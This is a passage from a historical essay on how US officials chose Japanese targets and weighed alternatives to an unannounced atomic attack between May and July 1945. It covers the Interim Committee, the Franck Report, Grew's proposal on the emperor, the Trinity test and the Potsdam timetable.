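Groves tried again in July to restore Kyoto to the target list. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* excerpts an interview from about 1963 in which Groves said that Kyoto would have been the first city bombed. Groves later claimed to have supported Stimson's veto, but in the interview he still treated it as "interference." Wellerstein warns that the recollections are late and self-justifying, which makes the "interference" remark more credible, since it does not help Groves's claim. The episode shows that a civilian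 official could remove the committee's first choice in a morning, but also that he had to ask for the list to learn what was on it.

### A committee for the postwar world

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in early May with Truman's approval. He and other project leaders wanted a body to advise on atomic energy until a permanent organization could take over, hence the name. Its official task was to study wartime controls and publicity and make recommendations on postwar research, development, controls and legislation. This description does not include how to use the bomb against Japan.

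Stimson chaired the committee, and his assistant George Harrison took over when he was absent. The other members were:

- Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy
- William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state
- Vannevar Bush and James Conant
- Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- James Byrnes, as Truman's personal representative

Marshall and Groves were not members of the Interim Committee but attended several meetings. A Scientific Panel gave technical advice. Its members were Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the panel was also meant to calm scientists who were uneasy about military use. Its members could tell their colleagues that the panel had complete freedom to present its views. The museum cites two protests as evidence of this unease, the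 Franck Report and Leo Szilard's petition, but both came after the panel first met with the committee.

Groves gave a more cynical explanation, saying that the Interim Committee's purpose was less to obtain advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made the decision alone. He was speaking long afterwards and had little reason to exaggerate civilian influence over his project. Still, his explanation fits the committee's timing, since it first met on 9 May, when the Army had already trained the crews and the Target Committee was at work. It fits less well with how much time the members spent on unsolved postwar problems.

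The Interim Committee met in Stimson's office on 31 May from 10:00 to 4:15, with an hour for lunch. Stimson opened by telling the members to think of the project as "a new relationship of man to the universe," not simply as a source of weapons. Most of the morning's discussion was about the years after the war. Oppenheimer discussed the possibility of a far more powerful bomb, Lawrence recommended building up a stockpile, and Marshall suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch Trinity. Byrnes dominated a long debate about what to tell the Soviet Union.

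Burr lists other topics from the day's notes, including secrecy, cooperation with friendly powers and the problem of "undesirable scientists," so the bomb's effect on Japan was one subject among several. The committee had much the same priorities in July. The first item on 19 July, three days after Trinity, was a proposal by Bush and Conant for a study of future research, according to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945).

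### The war plant and the workers' houses

The members began discussing Japan over lunch, when they briefly considered a demonstration, and continued after the formal meeting resumed at 2:15. Marshall had left for other business. The notes record "much discussion concerning various types of targets and the effects to be produced," but not who argued for what.

Stimson then concluded, with general agreement, that the United States would give Japan no warning and could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should try to make a profound psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested that the best target would be a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses, and Stimson agreed.

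Conant's formula specified a military target, which Stimson wanted, surrounded by enough people to produce the shock that the committee also wanted. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Burr cites, calls the result an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing. The workers' houses would contain civilians, including women and children, so the plan required killing them even if the bomb landed exactly on the plant.

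Why Stimson accepted Conant's target is unclear, because he had spent much of May arguing for restraint in bombing. Malloy offers several conjectures. The bomb's design favoured a city as the target, and Groves and Oppenheimer supported using it on one. The fire raids had made attacks on cities more familiar. Stimson had also just saved Kyoto and may have seen Conant's target as an acceptable compromise. He may also have persuaded himself that a factory with houses around it was mainly a military target.

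Marshall's absence that afternoon may also have mattered, since only two days earlier he had suggested a naval base as the first target. The historian Robert Newman, a strong defender of the bombings, has conceded that the outcome might well have been different if Marshall had stayed. This is possible, but Marshall would have had to overcome the advice of Oppenheimer and Groves, and no other bomb was available.

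On 1 June the committee met again, this time with four industrialists whose companies had helped to build the bomb. According to Gosling, they were Walter Carpenter of DuPont, James White of Tennessee Eastman, George Bucher of Westinghouse and James Rafferty of Union Carbide. The committee then agreed to advise Stimson that, although the final selection of the target was "essentially a military decision," the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without prior warning.

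The words "as soon as possible" meant as soon as the bomb was ready, and Groves's schedule already assumed this. The committee set no date and no conditions, such as a successful test or a Japanese refusal of new terms, so the timing depended on bomb production and the weather.

### Two descriptions of one attack

Three days separated the Target Committee's last meeting from Conant's suggestion. The two groups were describing the same mission.

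| | Target Committee, 28 May | Interim Committee, 31 May and 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Where to aim | The centre of the city | A vital war plant |
| Place of war industry | No role as a precise target | The object of the attack |
| Place of housing | Within the area of greatest damage | Close around the plant |
| Who makes the final choice | The unit at its base, for the aiming point | The military, for the target |

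The disagreement began only on 28 May, when the Target Committee chose three cities whose industries lay on the outskirts and decided to disregard those industries. On 11 May the committee had said that a military objective should lie within a larger area vulnerable to blast. Conant's war plant would have met that requirement, as would Kokura Arsenal, which was then fourth on the committee's list.

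Groves was in a position to notice this because the Target Committee reported to him, he had discussed its recommendations with Stimson on 30 May, and he attended the meeting on 31 May. Malloy finds no evidence that Groves corrected Stimson or Conant then or later, and argues that he apparently withheld what he knew about the aiming points. In Malloy's account, Groves's silence made it easier for Stimson to believe that he was not intentionally targeting civilians.

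The 509th followed the Target Committee. Its crews on Tinian could choose the aiming points that would do the most damage to a city as a whole. Tibbets wrote to Bernstein in 1998 that he was responsible for the aiming points and did not have to clear them with anyone. The condition Stimson had accepted on 31 May therefore never became an instruction to the men who carried out the attack.

Malloy's evidence for deliberate concealment is weaker than his evidence for the mismatch. The notes of the afternoon discussion are so brief that Groves could have spoken without the notes recording it. Stimson had demanded the Target Committee's report the day before, so he may have read the recommendation about city centres. Conant had known since the summer of 1944 what kind of damage Los Alamos expected the bomb to do. Groves may also have thought he had nothing to correct, since the Interim Committee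 left the final selection to the military.

Even so, Groves had a reason to say nothing. If he had explained that the bomb would probably miss the large war plants, Stimson might have reopened the question of targets for a second day. Malloy calls the difference between the plans minor in some respects, because both would kill thousands of civilians. But it mattered a great deal to the people who lived in different parts of the city, and to what Stimson believed he was recommending to the president.

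### The advice reaches Truman

Stimson presented the Interim Committee's recommendations to Truman on 6 June, 40 days before Trinity, after the two men had discussed a dispute with General Charles de Gaulle over French troops in Italian territory. If Stimson used the committee's wording for the target, Truman heard it described as a war plant, not a city centre.

Stimson also told Truman that he wanted to hold the air force to precision bombing in Japan. He did not want the United States to gain a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities," and he was "a little fearful" that the air force would bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon would not have a fair background against which to show its strength. According to Stimson's diary, Truman laughed and said he understood. Stimson then ran out of time for the rest of his agenda.

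His two reasons conflict, because the first is an argument against destroying cities and the second assumes that the United States will destroy at least one with an atomic bomb. The diary does not record Truman asking about this or about the target. Malloy thinks Truman was still preoccupied with the Soviet Union and preparations for the conference with Stalin.

Groves, in the interview that Wellerstein includes, dismissed the idea that a president would have signed a formal paper ordering the bomb's use on a certain place after a certain date. "That is not the way it was done," he said. Malloy nevertheless treats the 6 June meeting as a turning point. By then the leading political, military and scientific figures had accepted that the United States would use the bomb on Japanese cities without warning Japan about it and without first approaching the Soviet Union about international control.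 Truman could still have changed any of this in the two months before Hiroshima, but he would have had to raise the matter himself or listen to someone who did.

### The questions outside both committees' work

Nobody asked either committee whether the United States should use the bomb at all. The Target Committee's task assumed an attack, and the Interim Committee's official task mainly concerned the period after one. Members of the Interim Committee discussed a demonstration over lunch, but Arthur Compton later recalled that it had seemed "a foregone conclusion" that the government would use the bomb.

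Neither committee had to decide what terms Japan should receive. Stimson and Marshall had put off that subject at a meeting on 29 May with State Department officials and others. Stimson wrote in his diary that the meeting was awkward because he could not mention the bomb in front of some of them. Secrecy thus kept people who knew about Japan out of the discussion of the bomb, and the officials who took part in it had no policy on surrender.

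The Interim Committee had no expert on Japan at its meetings. Oppenheimer said later, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." The committee's members wanted to make a deep impression on the inhabitants of a city, but they did not work out how this would persuade the leaders in Tokyo to end the war.

The recommendations also did not cover what should happen after the first explosion. They included no pause for Japan to respond and did not specify who would decide whether to drop a second bomb.

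## May to July 1945: the alternatives raised and where each one stopped

Between 28 May and 17 July 1945, officials and scientists proposed offering Japan new surrender terms, bombing a naval base first, giving a warning, or demonstrating the bomb where it would kill nobody. The government could have offered new terms while Los Alamos was still finishing the bomb. A demonstration would have used one of the two bombs expected by early August, and waiting for Japan's answer would have delayed the attack on a city.

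### Grew's proposal on the emperor

Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo, was acting secretary of state while the secretary, Edward Stettinius, attended a conference in San Francisco. On 28 May Grew told Truman that the greatest obstacle to surrender was the Japanese belief that it would mean the end of the emperor and the throne. He asked for a public statement guaranteeing the emperor's future, and thought the recent fire raids on Tokyo made it a good time for one. By Grew's account, which Malloy cites, Truman replied that he had been thinking along the same lines. He told Grew to clear the idea with Stimson, Marshall and James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy.

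In a mid-May memorandum to Stimson, former president Herbert Hoover also urged the government to offer Japan clear terms and avoid an invasion. His terms would have let Japan keep part of its empire. According to Burr, General George Lincoln, an Army planner, commented on 4 June that the terms were militarily acceptable but probably unworkable. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, gave Stimson his own paper on 28 May, arguing that the United States could achieve all its aims in Japan without using the term "unconditional surrender."

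Grew, Stimson, Marshall and Forrestal met the next day, along with several officials who did not know about the bomb. Stimson said he was inclined to soften the terms but that the timing was wrong. Marshall agreed, and the meeting ended without a decision. Grew wrote in his diary that the delay was for "certain military reasons, not divulged." The reason was the bomb. Stimson wrote in his own diary that it "would govern the whole situation."

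In 1947 Stimson gave Grew a different explanation. He said American troops were having trouble on Okinawa and that a concession might have looked weak. Malloy doubts this, since no account from the time mentions Okinawa as a reason and the fighting there was not secret. Stimson and Marshall could also have agreed on new terms privately and announced them later.

William Castle, a former State Department official, suspected that the two men wanted the war to last long enough for them to try the bomb on a city. The evidence is against him. Stimson wrote to Marshall on 30 May endorsing McCloy's suggestion, and McCloy noted that they had only postponed the question and would have to consider it again before using the bomb. Stimson apparently expected to know better how to combine the bomb with diplomacy once it was nearly ready.

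Grew tried again in June, with a draft statement that Truman could release when Okinawa fell. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State*, Grew recorded that Truman told him on the morning of 18 June that he liked the idea but wanted to hold it until he could discuss it with Churchill and Stalin at the "Big Three" meeting. Truman had in front of him Stettinius's telegram of 15 June, *The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State*, which suggested that three or four powers might issue a joint demand at or after that meeting, perhaps with assurances to Japan about its future. Grew admitted that the effect of a statement was "all guesswork," but he thought it could do no harm and that the sooner Truman made it, the better.

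Truman could have accepted Grew's proposal without changing the Manhattan Project's schedule. The proposal could have prevented the bombing only if it led Japan to surrender first, and nobody knows whether it would have.

### Marshall's naval base

When the others left Stimson's office on 29 May, Marshall and McCloy stayed to discuss the bomb. Marshall said the first target might be a "straight military" objective, such as a large naval installation. If that did not produce a complete result, he thought the United States should name several large manufacturing areas, tell the Japanese that it intended to destroy those areas, and warn the people there to leave. He wanted a clear record of American warnings because he expected the country to be condemned if it used such force badly.

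Four days earlier, Stimson's aides had outlined a presidential statement, to be released after the attack, that similarly called for a military target "like a naval base if possible."

Marshall's proposal contradicted the Target Committee's recommendations. Burr describes this as apparent dissent, but Marshall had not yet seen the recommendations. He made the proposal in a private conversation, and McCloy's memorandum of it records no decision. Two days later, in Marshall's absence, the Interim Committee chose a war plant as the target instead.

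Marshall's plan would have delayed the second attack but not the first, because the 509th could have bombed a naval base on the same day that it bombed Hiroshima. Before the second attack, the government would have had to judge the result of the first, issue the warnings and give people time to leave. The strike order of 25 July included none of these steps.

### Lawrence's suggestion and the Franck Report

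Ernest Lawrence, of the Scientific Panel, suggested on 31 May that a demonstration might convince the Japanese to surrender, and the members discussed it over lunch. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* lists four objections: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area, they might shoot down the aircraft, and the weapon would lose its shock value. Lawrence recalled in a letter of 17 August 1945 that Oppenheimer and Groves had also said the only way to demonstrate the bomb was to attack "a real target of built-up structures." Oppenheimer had agreed with Parsons on this the previous autumn.

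On 2 June Arthur Compton briefed scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago on the Interim Committee's conclusions. The laboratory had finished its main task, working out the science behind the Hanford reactors, so its staff had more time than their colleagues at Los Alamos to think about the consequences. They formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and a refugee from Europe. Its members included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, and it finished its report on 11 June.

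The Franck Report, which Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) quotes at length, was mainly about the years after the war. It argued that only mutual trust could produce an international agreement to prevent nuclear war. If the United States secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and then used it without warning, the report argued, other countries would not believe that it wanted to abolish the weapon. The report recommended setting off the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. It accepted that a surprise attack might save American lives, but said that the loss of confidence abroad could outweigh this.

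They also argued that if international control proved impossible, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the weapon. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They argued that the United States should therefore delay the race for as long as it could. This is a reasonable argument against an early attack, but also against a demonstration, which would reveal the weapon just as clearly.

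### The Scientific Panel's reply

The Scientific Panel answered the Interim Committee on 16 June. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) described the Franck Report's position without naming the report. They wrote that some scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would harm the American position in later negotiations. Others stressed the chance to save American lives and believed that military use would improve international prospects. The panel was closer to the second group and wrote, "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war."

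The four physicists then wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. That weakens their conclusion about a demonstration. They could judge how an explosion over a desert would look, but whether it would end the war depended on the leaders in Tokyo, about whom they knew very little.

The panel also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, about the work before using the bomb, and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. This would have met part of Franck's concern about trust.

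The Interim Committee took up the reply on 21 June and reaffirmed its advice. The wording quoted by Teaching American History changes the target slightly, allowing a military installation as well as a war plant, provided that homes or other vulnerable buildings stood nearby. The committee went much less far than the panel on telling other countries. According to Gosling, it advised Truman to mention at the coming conference that the Americans planned to attack Japan with a new type of weapon.

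The demonstration received more attention than any other alternative to bombing a city. Senior advisers discussed it on 31 May, the panel answered in writing on 16 June, and the committee confirmed the answer on 21 June. That was 25 days before the Trinity test, so nobody had yet seen an atomic explosion.

### How good were the objections?

Whether a demonstration was practical depended partly on the site. The Japanese could have moved prisoners there or attacked the aircraft only if the United States announced a site in Japan. A barren island or an American desert would have avoided both problems, but it would have strengthened Parsons's old objection that a crater in an empty place might not impress anyone. Japanese observers would also have had to travel there during the war.

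The risk of a dud depended on which bomb the government used. In June the implosion design was untested and could well have failed in front of foreign observers. Los Alamos had great confidence in the gun bomb, but had enough uranium for only one. The implosion bomb was much less risky after the test on 16 July, but the committee had already given its advice. A bomb could also have failed in a surprise attack, but the United States would not have had to explain the failure because it would not have announced the attack beforehand.

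The shortage of bombs was a stronger objection. According to a telegram that reached Stimson on 24 July, which Wellerstein reproduces, the first combat implosion bomb would be ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August. Little Boy was nearly ready as well. If the United States had used Little Boy for a demonstration, it would have had one bomb left for early August and would have waited about 18 days for the next. The invasion was not due until 1 November, so the United States could have replaced the bomb well before the landing.

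The wait would still have led to deaths. In *With General Groves* (about 1963), an interview with the television producer Fred Freed, Groves put American losses in the Pacific at about 250 men a day, which would be about 4,500 over 18 days. This is probably too high for August, because the battle for Okinawa had ended in June, and Groves was defending his position long afterwards. But Asian civilians and soldiers were dying too, and anyone arguing for a demonstration has to accept some deaths from the delay in return for a chance of avoiding many more.

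Groves's main objection in the interview was the loss of surprise. He thought surprise was one reason Japan surrendered so quickly, and that after a warning the Japanese would have done everything they could to bring down the next aircraft. He also said a demonstration would have taken months and started a "terrific argument" at home, with scientists demanding a better design.

The claim that a simple demonstration would have taken months is hard to accept, since the project was already preparing a test in the desert. The claimed danger to a later aircraft is more plausible, because the 509th planned to send its bomber without the usual formation. Surprise may have mattered to the surrender, but the Soviet Union declared war two days after Hiroshima, so the effect of surprise is very hard to isolate.

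The best evidence that a demonstration would have failed is that Japan did not surrender in the three days between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. An explosion on an empty island seems unlikely to have persuaded its leaders faster than the loss of a city. This supports the panel on the question it chose to answer, how to end the war with Japan. Franck's group cared more about whether other countries would trust the United States afterwards, and a demonstration might have helped with that even if Japan had ignored it. Neither the panel nor the Interim Committee answered that argument in detail.

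### The White House meeting of 18 June

A few hours after telling Grew to wait, Truman met his military chiefs to review the plan to invade Kyushu. Marshall described a force of 766,700 men against perhaps 350,000 Japanese troops. He expected casualties in the first 30 days to be no higher than on Luzon in the Philippines, where American forces had lost 31,000 killed, wounded and missing. He thought the Japanese might give up before complete defeat if they faced the bombing and blockade, a landing, and perhaps Soviet entry into the war. Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, pointed out that the government could stop the preparations later. Truman approved the Kyushu operation and left the decision on any further landing for later.

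The minutes, as abridged by Teaching American History, also contain a short argument about surrender terms. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, said insisting on unconditional surrender would only make the Japanese desperate and increase American casualties. Truman replied that he had left Congress free to act on the subject, but that he could not change public opinion at that time. Stimson spoke of a large "submerged class" in Japan that did not favour the war, and wanted to reach these people before an invasion drove them to fight. McCloy said it was a good time to study every way of bringing out their influence.

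McCloy gave a fuller account in 1953, which the State Department's editors summarize in a note to *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*. He wrote that those at the meeting had discussed telling Japan, before dropping an atomic bomb, that the United States had one. Neither Stimson nor the Joint Chiefs liked the idea, partly because the bomb might not work.

The minutes do not mention this discussion or the bomb, but they refer to "certain other matters," which the editors think may have included the discussion. This is plausible because a note-taker would have had good reason to keep the bomb secret. The details, however, come from a recollection eight years after the event.

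In a note written after the surrender, Truman said he had learned at that time that the bomb might be tested within thirty days, and had suggested giving Japan a chance to surrender after the test. Grew's record from that morning confirms that Truman had decided to wait, but for the meeting with Churchill and Stalin, not the test. Truman may have had both in mind, or he may have remembered events as more planned than they were.

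A warning that named the bomb would not necessarily have delayed the attack, since Truman could have issued it the day after the Trinity test and still given Japan almost three weeks to answer. The possibility that the bomb would fail was a good reason not to warn Japan in June, but a much weaker one after the test.

### Bard's memorandum and Stimson's terms

Ralph Bard was on the Interim Committee when it advised against a warning. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, sent to Stimson on 27 June, Bard (1945) wrote that he had always felt Japan should be warned. He asked for perhaps two or three days' notice, mainly because of America's reputation for humanity and fair play.

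Bard also thought the Japanese government might be looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast after the Big Three conference. They could explain the Soviet position, give some information about atomic power, and pass on whatever assurances Truman wished to make about the emperor. Bard did not think anyone in the country could estimate the chances of success, and said "the only way to find out is to try it out."

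A warning of two or three days would have caused little or no delay. The meeting in China would have required Truman to hold back a bomb that was ready to use, because the conference ended on 2 August and the strike order allowed an attack from about 3 August.

Stimson gave Truman a proposal of his own on 2 July. It included the warning to Japan and the reassurance about the throne that Bard wanted, but not the secret meeting. McCloy and others had been working on the same ideas since May, so it is unclear how much Bard influenced the proposal.

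In his memorandum, Stimson argued that an invasion would probably commit the Japanese to fighting to the last, at great cost to both sides. He also noted that Japan had no allies and was very vulnerable to blockade and bombing. He did not believe the Japanese were all "mad fanatics", and he thought enough liberal leaders survived to rebuild the country. He proposed that the United States, Britain, China and, if it had entered the war, the Soviet Union should jointly call on Japan to surrender. They would demand disarmament and occupation, but promise to leave once Japan had a peaceful and representative government.

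Stimson added that a statement allowing a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty would "substantially add to the chances of acceptance." The draft proclamation he enclosed contained such a clause. The State Department telephoned the next day to suggest a stricter version that would have required Japan to satisfy the "peace-loving nations" that its government would never again become aggressive.

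Stimson's papers are inconsistent about when to give the warning. In the memorandum, he wanted to give it well before the invasion, which was four months away, so that Japanese opinion had "ample time" to respond. In his covering letter, he wrote that the government would almost certainly deliver the warning in conjunction with the use of the bomb, which he expected in about a month. He had left the bomb out of the draft and said it would be easy to add later.

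Truman took the question to Potsdam without settling it. By 17 July Byrnes, now secretary of state, had agreed with former secretary Cordell Hull that the statement should wait and should leave out a "commitment" Hull had mentioned. Grew read Hull the reply from Byrnes over the telephone that day and recorded the call in another *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State*. The Potsdam Declaration of 26 July contained neither Stimson's clause on the dynasty nor any mention of the atomic bomb.

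### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

In July Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, asked 150 of its scientists how the United States should use the bomb.

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Use it as a weapon in the way that would bring surrender with the fewest Allied casualties | 15% |
| Have the military demonstrate it in Japan, then use it as a weapon if Japan does not surrender | 46% |
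| Demonstrate it in the United States before Japanese observers, who could then urge surrender at home | 26% |
| Use it only in a public demonstration | 11% |
| Do not use it in combat, and keep it secret | 2% |

About 83 percent wanted a demonstration of some kind, so Franck's group was not a small minority in Chicago. But the first two options, which together drew 61 percent, explicitly allowed the military to use the bomb as a weapon, so the result does not show that most of the scientists opposed bombing Japan. The most popular answer did not specify whether a military demonstration in Japan meant an empty site or a real target. The Scientific Panel had already described a similar range of opinion to the Interim Committee in June, but without numbers.

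Szilard had met Byrnes in the spring and found him unsympathetic, and he wanted to reach Truman directly. In July he drafted a petition to Truman, which 70 scientists signed. It asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, it asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding.

Szilard asked the physicist Edward Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos. Teller first consulted Oppenheimer, who told him that politicians in Washington were already considering the question and that the laboratory's scientists should stay out of it. Nobody at Los Alamos signed. Groves was looking for evidence that Szilard had broken security rules, and on 4 July he wrote to ask Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, for information. Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been "good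 to the point of brusqueness."

The final version of the petition is dated 17 July, the day after Trinity. It went up the Manhattan Project's chain of command but never reached Truman. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists a copy in the records of the Army's chief of engineers, in a file on the Scientific Panel.

Szilard's petition might not have changed the schedule even if Truman had read it, because it did not ask him to tell Japan about the bomb and set no minimum time for Japan to respond. Truman could have answered that the Potsdam Declaration published the terms and that Japan had refused them, though Szilard could have replied that terms which did not mention the emperor were not detailed.

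### Rejected, postponed or never delivered

| Proposal | Made to | What happened | Likely effect on the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew: assurance on the emperor, 28 May | Truman | Stimson and Marshall postponed it on 29 May, Truman on 18 June | None, unless Japan surrendered first |
| Marshall: naval base first, 29 May | Stimson | The Interim Committee chose a war plant | A different target, on the same date |
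| Lawrence and Franck: demonstration, 31 May and 11 June | Interim Committee and its panel | Both bodies rejected it | A delay of days or weeks |
| Warning that named the bomb, 18 June | Truman and his advisers | Stimson and the Joint Chiefs opposed it, by McCloy's account | Little or none, if given straight after Trinity |
| Bard: warning and secret contact, 27 June | Stimson | Stimson's paper of 2 July included a warning but no contact | A delay if emissaries met the Japanese |
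| Stimson: terms including the dynasty, 2 July | Truman | Truman took it to Potsdam, where the clause on the dynasty fell out | None, unless Japan surrendered first |
| Szilard: petition, 17 July | Truman | It never reached him | Probably none |

Officials could explain why they rejected the demonstration, and their reasons were mostly sound as far as Japan was concerned. They never rejected Grew's proposal in this way. Stimson and Truman both said they liked it, but each put it off until he expected to be better placed to decide. Malloy argues that the meeting of 29 May was almost certainly the best chance to link the surrender terms to the plans for the bomb, because the leaders at Potsdam had too many other problems and too little time.

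Work on the bomb continued through both postponements. Japan's leaders would have had 69 days to consider new terms before Hiroshima if Truman had issued them on 29 May, and 44 days if he had issued them when Okinawa fell. They had 11 days to consider the Potsdam Declaration.

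## 16 to 26 July 1945: the Trinity test, Potsdam and the strike order

In April Groves told Truman to expect the first test of an implosion bomb in early July, and Los Alamos planned it for 4 July. The work ran late, and according to *The Atomic Bomb Detonates* (2022), Oppenheimer moved the test on 14 June to between 13 and 23 July. On 30 June the organizers chose 16 July as the earliest day. Forecasters expected better weather on the 18th and 19th, but the Potsdam conference was about to open and Truman needed the result.

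Atomic Archive's *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test* gives a more technical account of the same decision. On 30 June, the division leaders at Los Alamos each reported how soon their work could be ready, and 16 July was the earliest date they could meet. The two accounts are compatible, since the state of the work ruled out an earlier test and the conference probably explains why nobody waited two or three more days for clear skies. Waiting would have shortened the interval between Trinity and Hiroshima to 18 or 19 days without changing the date of the attack, which depended on the uranium bomb.

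It is harder to show that Truman moved the conference for the test. The main evidence is the diary of Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, who wrote on 21 May that Truman wanted to put off talks with Stalin and Churchill until July, after the test. The Nuclear Museum accepts that Truman stalled for this reason. Burr notes that Alperovitz uses the entry to argue that Truman wanted the bomb for diplomatic leverage, while Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko deny that the timing had anything to do with intimidating the Soviet Union. The entry is better evidence that Truman delayed the talks than of why he wanted the result first, since he could have wanted it only to know how much he needed Soviet help against Japan. In May the test was still due on 4 July, almost two weeks before a mid-July conference, but by the end of June that margin had gone.

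Nobody asked Truman for a separate order to carry out the test. Anders (1988), in *The President and the Atomic Bomb*, traced its approval to two briefings. On 30 December 1944 Roosevelt approved a progress report in which Groves called a full-scale test probably desirable, though Anders thinks it unlikely that the two men discussed the test. On 25 April 1945 Truman raised no objection to Groves's plans. Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference."

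### The news reaches Truman

Groves described the test in a report to Stimson dated 18 July, *The Test* (Groves 1945). Forecasters had been almost certain that the weather would be good for the four days starting on the 17th, but gave the 16th only about an 80 percent chance. Thunderstorms crossed the area during the night, and many of the scientists urged a postponement. Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the explosion by an hour and a half, to 5:30 in the morning. Groves justified going ahead on the grounds that the complicated equipment might fail if left waiting.

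George Harrison, who was running the Interim Committee in Stimson's absence, sent the news to Potsdam disguised as a medical report. Harrison (1945) cabled that the doctors had operated that morning and that the results already exceeded expectations. Stimson took it to Truman and Byrnes at about 7:30 that evening. Two days later he brought a second cable, in which Harrison wrote that the "doctor", Groves, was confident that "the Little Boy is as husky as his big brother." The State Department's editors identify the big brother as Fat Man. If they are right, Groves was basing his confidence in the untested uranium bomb on a test of Fat Man's design.

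A courier delivered Groves's report to Stimson at 11:35 on 21 July. It described the power of the explosion, which neither cable had done for Truman. Groves estimated the energy at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT or more. Half a mile from the explosion, the blast had torn a 70-foot steel tower from its concrete foundations and left it flat on the ground. Groves wrote that he no longer considered the Pentagon a safe shelter from such a bomb.

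Stimson read the whole report aloud to Truman and Byrnes that afternoon. He wrote in his diary that it "tremendously pepped up" the president, who said it gave him an entirely new feeling of confidence. Churchill noticed a change in Truman at that day's session but did not know the cause until he read the report on 22 July. He then told Stimson that Truman had been "a changed man" and had bossed the whole meeting, according to the diary entry in the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*. Churchill was describing how Truman bargained with the Russians, so his remark does not show that the report changed Truman's mind about bombing Japan.

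Groves closed his report on the test by writing that "our real goal is still before us" and that the battle test was what counted. He did not treat the success as calling for a new decision either.

### Waiting for a date

On the day of the test, Stimson argued for an immediate warning to Japan. In his memorandum to Truman, *The Conduct of the War with Japan* (Stimson, 1945), he wrote that American forces were gathering, Soviet entry into the war was looming, and Japan had reportedly tried to approach Moscow. He wanted to deliver the warning during the conference, "rather earlier than later." If the Japanese fought on, the United States would use its newer weapons and then issue a second, heavier warning.

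Byrnes rejected this the next morning. He described a different timetable, which Truman had apparently approved, and Stimson did not press the point. A warning on 17 July would have given Japan's leaders 20 days before Hiroshima instead of 11. The idea of holding the warning back for the bomb predated the test. An Army paper of 29 June, which Burr attributes to General Lincoln, recommended issuing the demand just before the bombardment of Japan reached its peak. Stimson or someone in his office wrote "S1", the code name for the atomic bomb, beside that sentence.

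Truman now needed to know when the bomb would be ready. On 21 July Harrison reported faster progress, and Stimson found Truman "intensely pleased by the accelerated timetable" the next morning. But General Arnold told Stimson that organizing the operation sooner would take considerable hard work.

At ten o'clock on 23 July Byrnes telephoned Stimson to ask about the timing. An hour later Truman told Stimson that he had the warning on his desk and meant to send it as soon as he heard the definite day of the operation. Stimson cabled Washington for a date. The reply from Harrison came that evening:

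| Period | Harrison's forecast for the first attack |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 August | Some chance |
| 4 to 5 August | Good chance |
| Before 10 August | Almost certain, barring an "unexpected relapse" |

These odds covered only the bomb. The weather was a separate risk, and that day Marshall had given Stimson a gloomy description of low cloud over Japan in the rainy season.

Stimson showed Truman the forecast at about 9:20 on 24 July. According to Stimson's diary (1945), Truman said it was just what he wanted and that "it gave him his cue for his warning." Truman had already sent the text of the warning to Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader, and would release it once Chiang agreed.

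According to a further cable (National Security Archive, 1945), the first implosion bomb would be ready about 6 August and the next 18 days later. Producing more than three a month would require a design change, which Groves thought sound.

Wellerstein thinks the cable on later bombs was the telegram that delighted Truman, while the State Department's editors think it was the forecast in the table. The editors are probably right. Stimson wrote that Truman's telegram had come the previous evening and that he had replied by asking about future supplies. The cable on later bombs looks like the answer to that question, which would mean it came afterwards. Truman also wrote in his diary on 25 July that the United States would use the bomb "between now and August 10th", which matches the forecast.

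If so, the telegram that prompted Truman to act mentioned one operation and no second bomb. Wellerstein doubts, for other reasons, that Truman understood two bombs would fall in quick succession. Even someone who read the later cable could have missed this, because it listed only one implosion bomb for early August and did not mention the uranium bomb.

### Kyoto, Nagasaki and a "purely military" target

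The military planners had not accepted Stimson's removal of Kyoto from the target list on 30 May. A target sheet of 2 July, which Wellerstein describes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, listed ordnance and aircraft-parts factories in the city and a new plant that could make an estimated 400 aircraft engines a month. The planners had also drawn a map with a 1.5-mile circle around an aiming point in the railway yards.

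On 21 July Harrison cabled that all of Stimson's military advisers working on the preparations "definitely favor your pet city." They wanted the crew to be free to make it the first choice among four possible targets, depending on conditions on the day.

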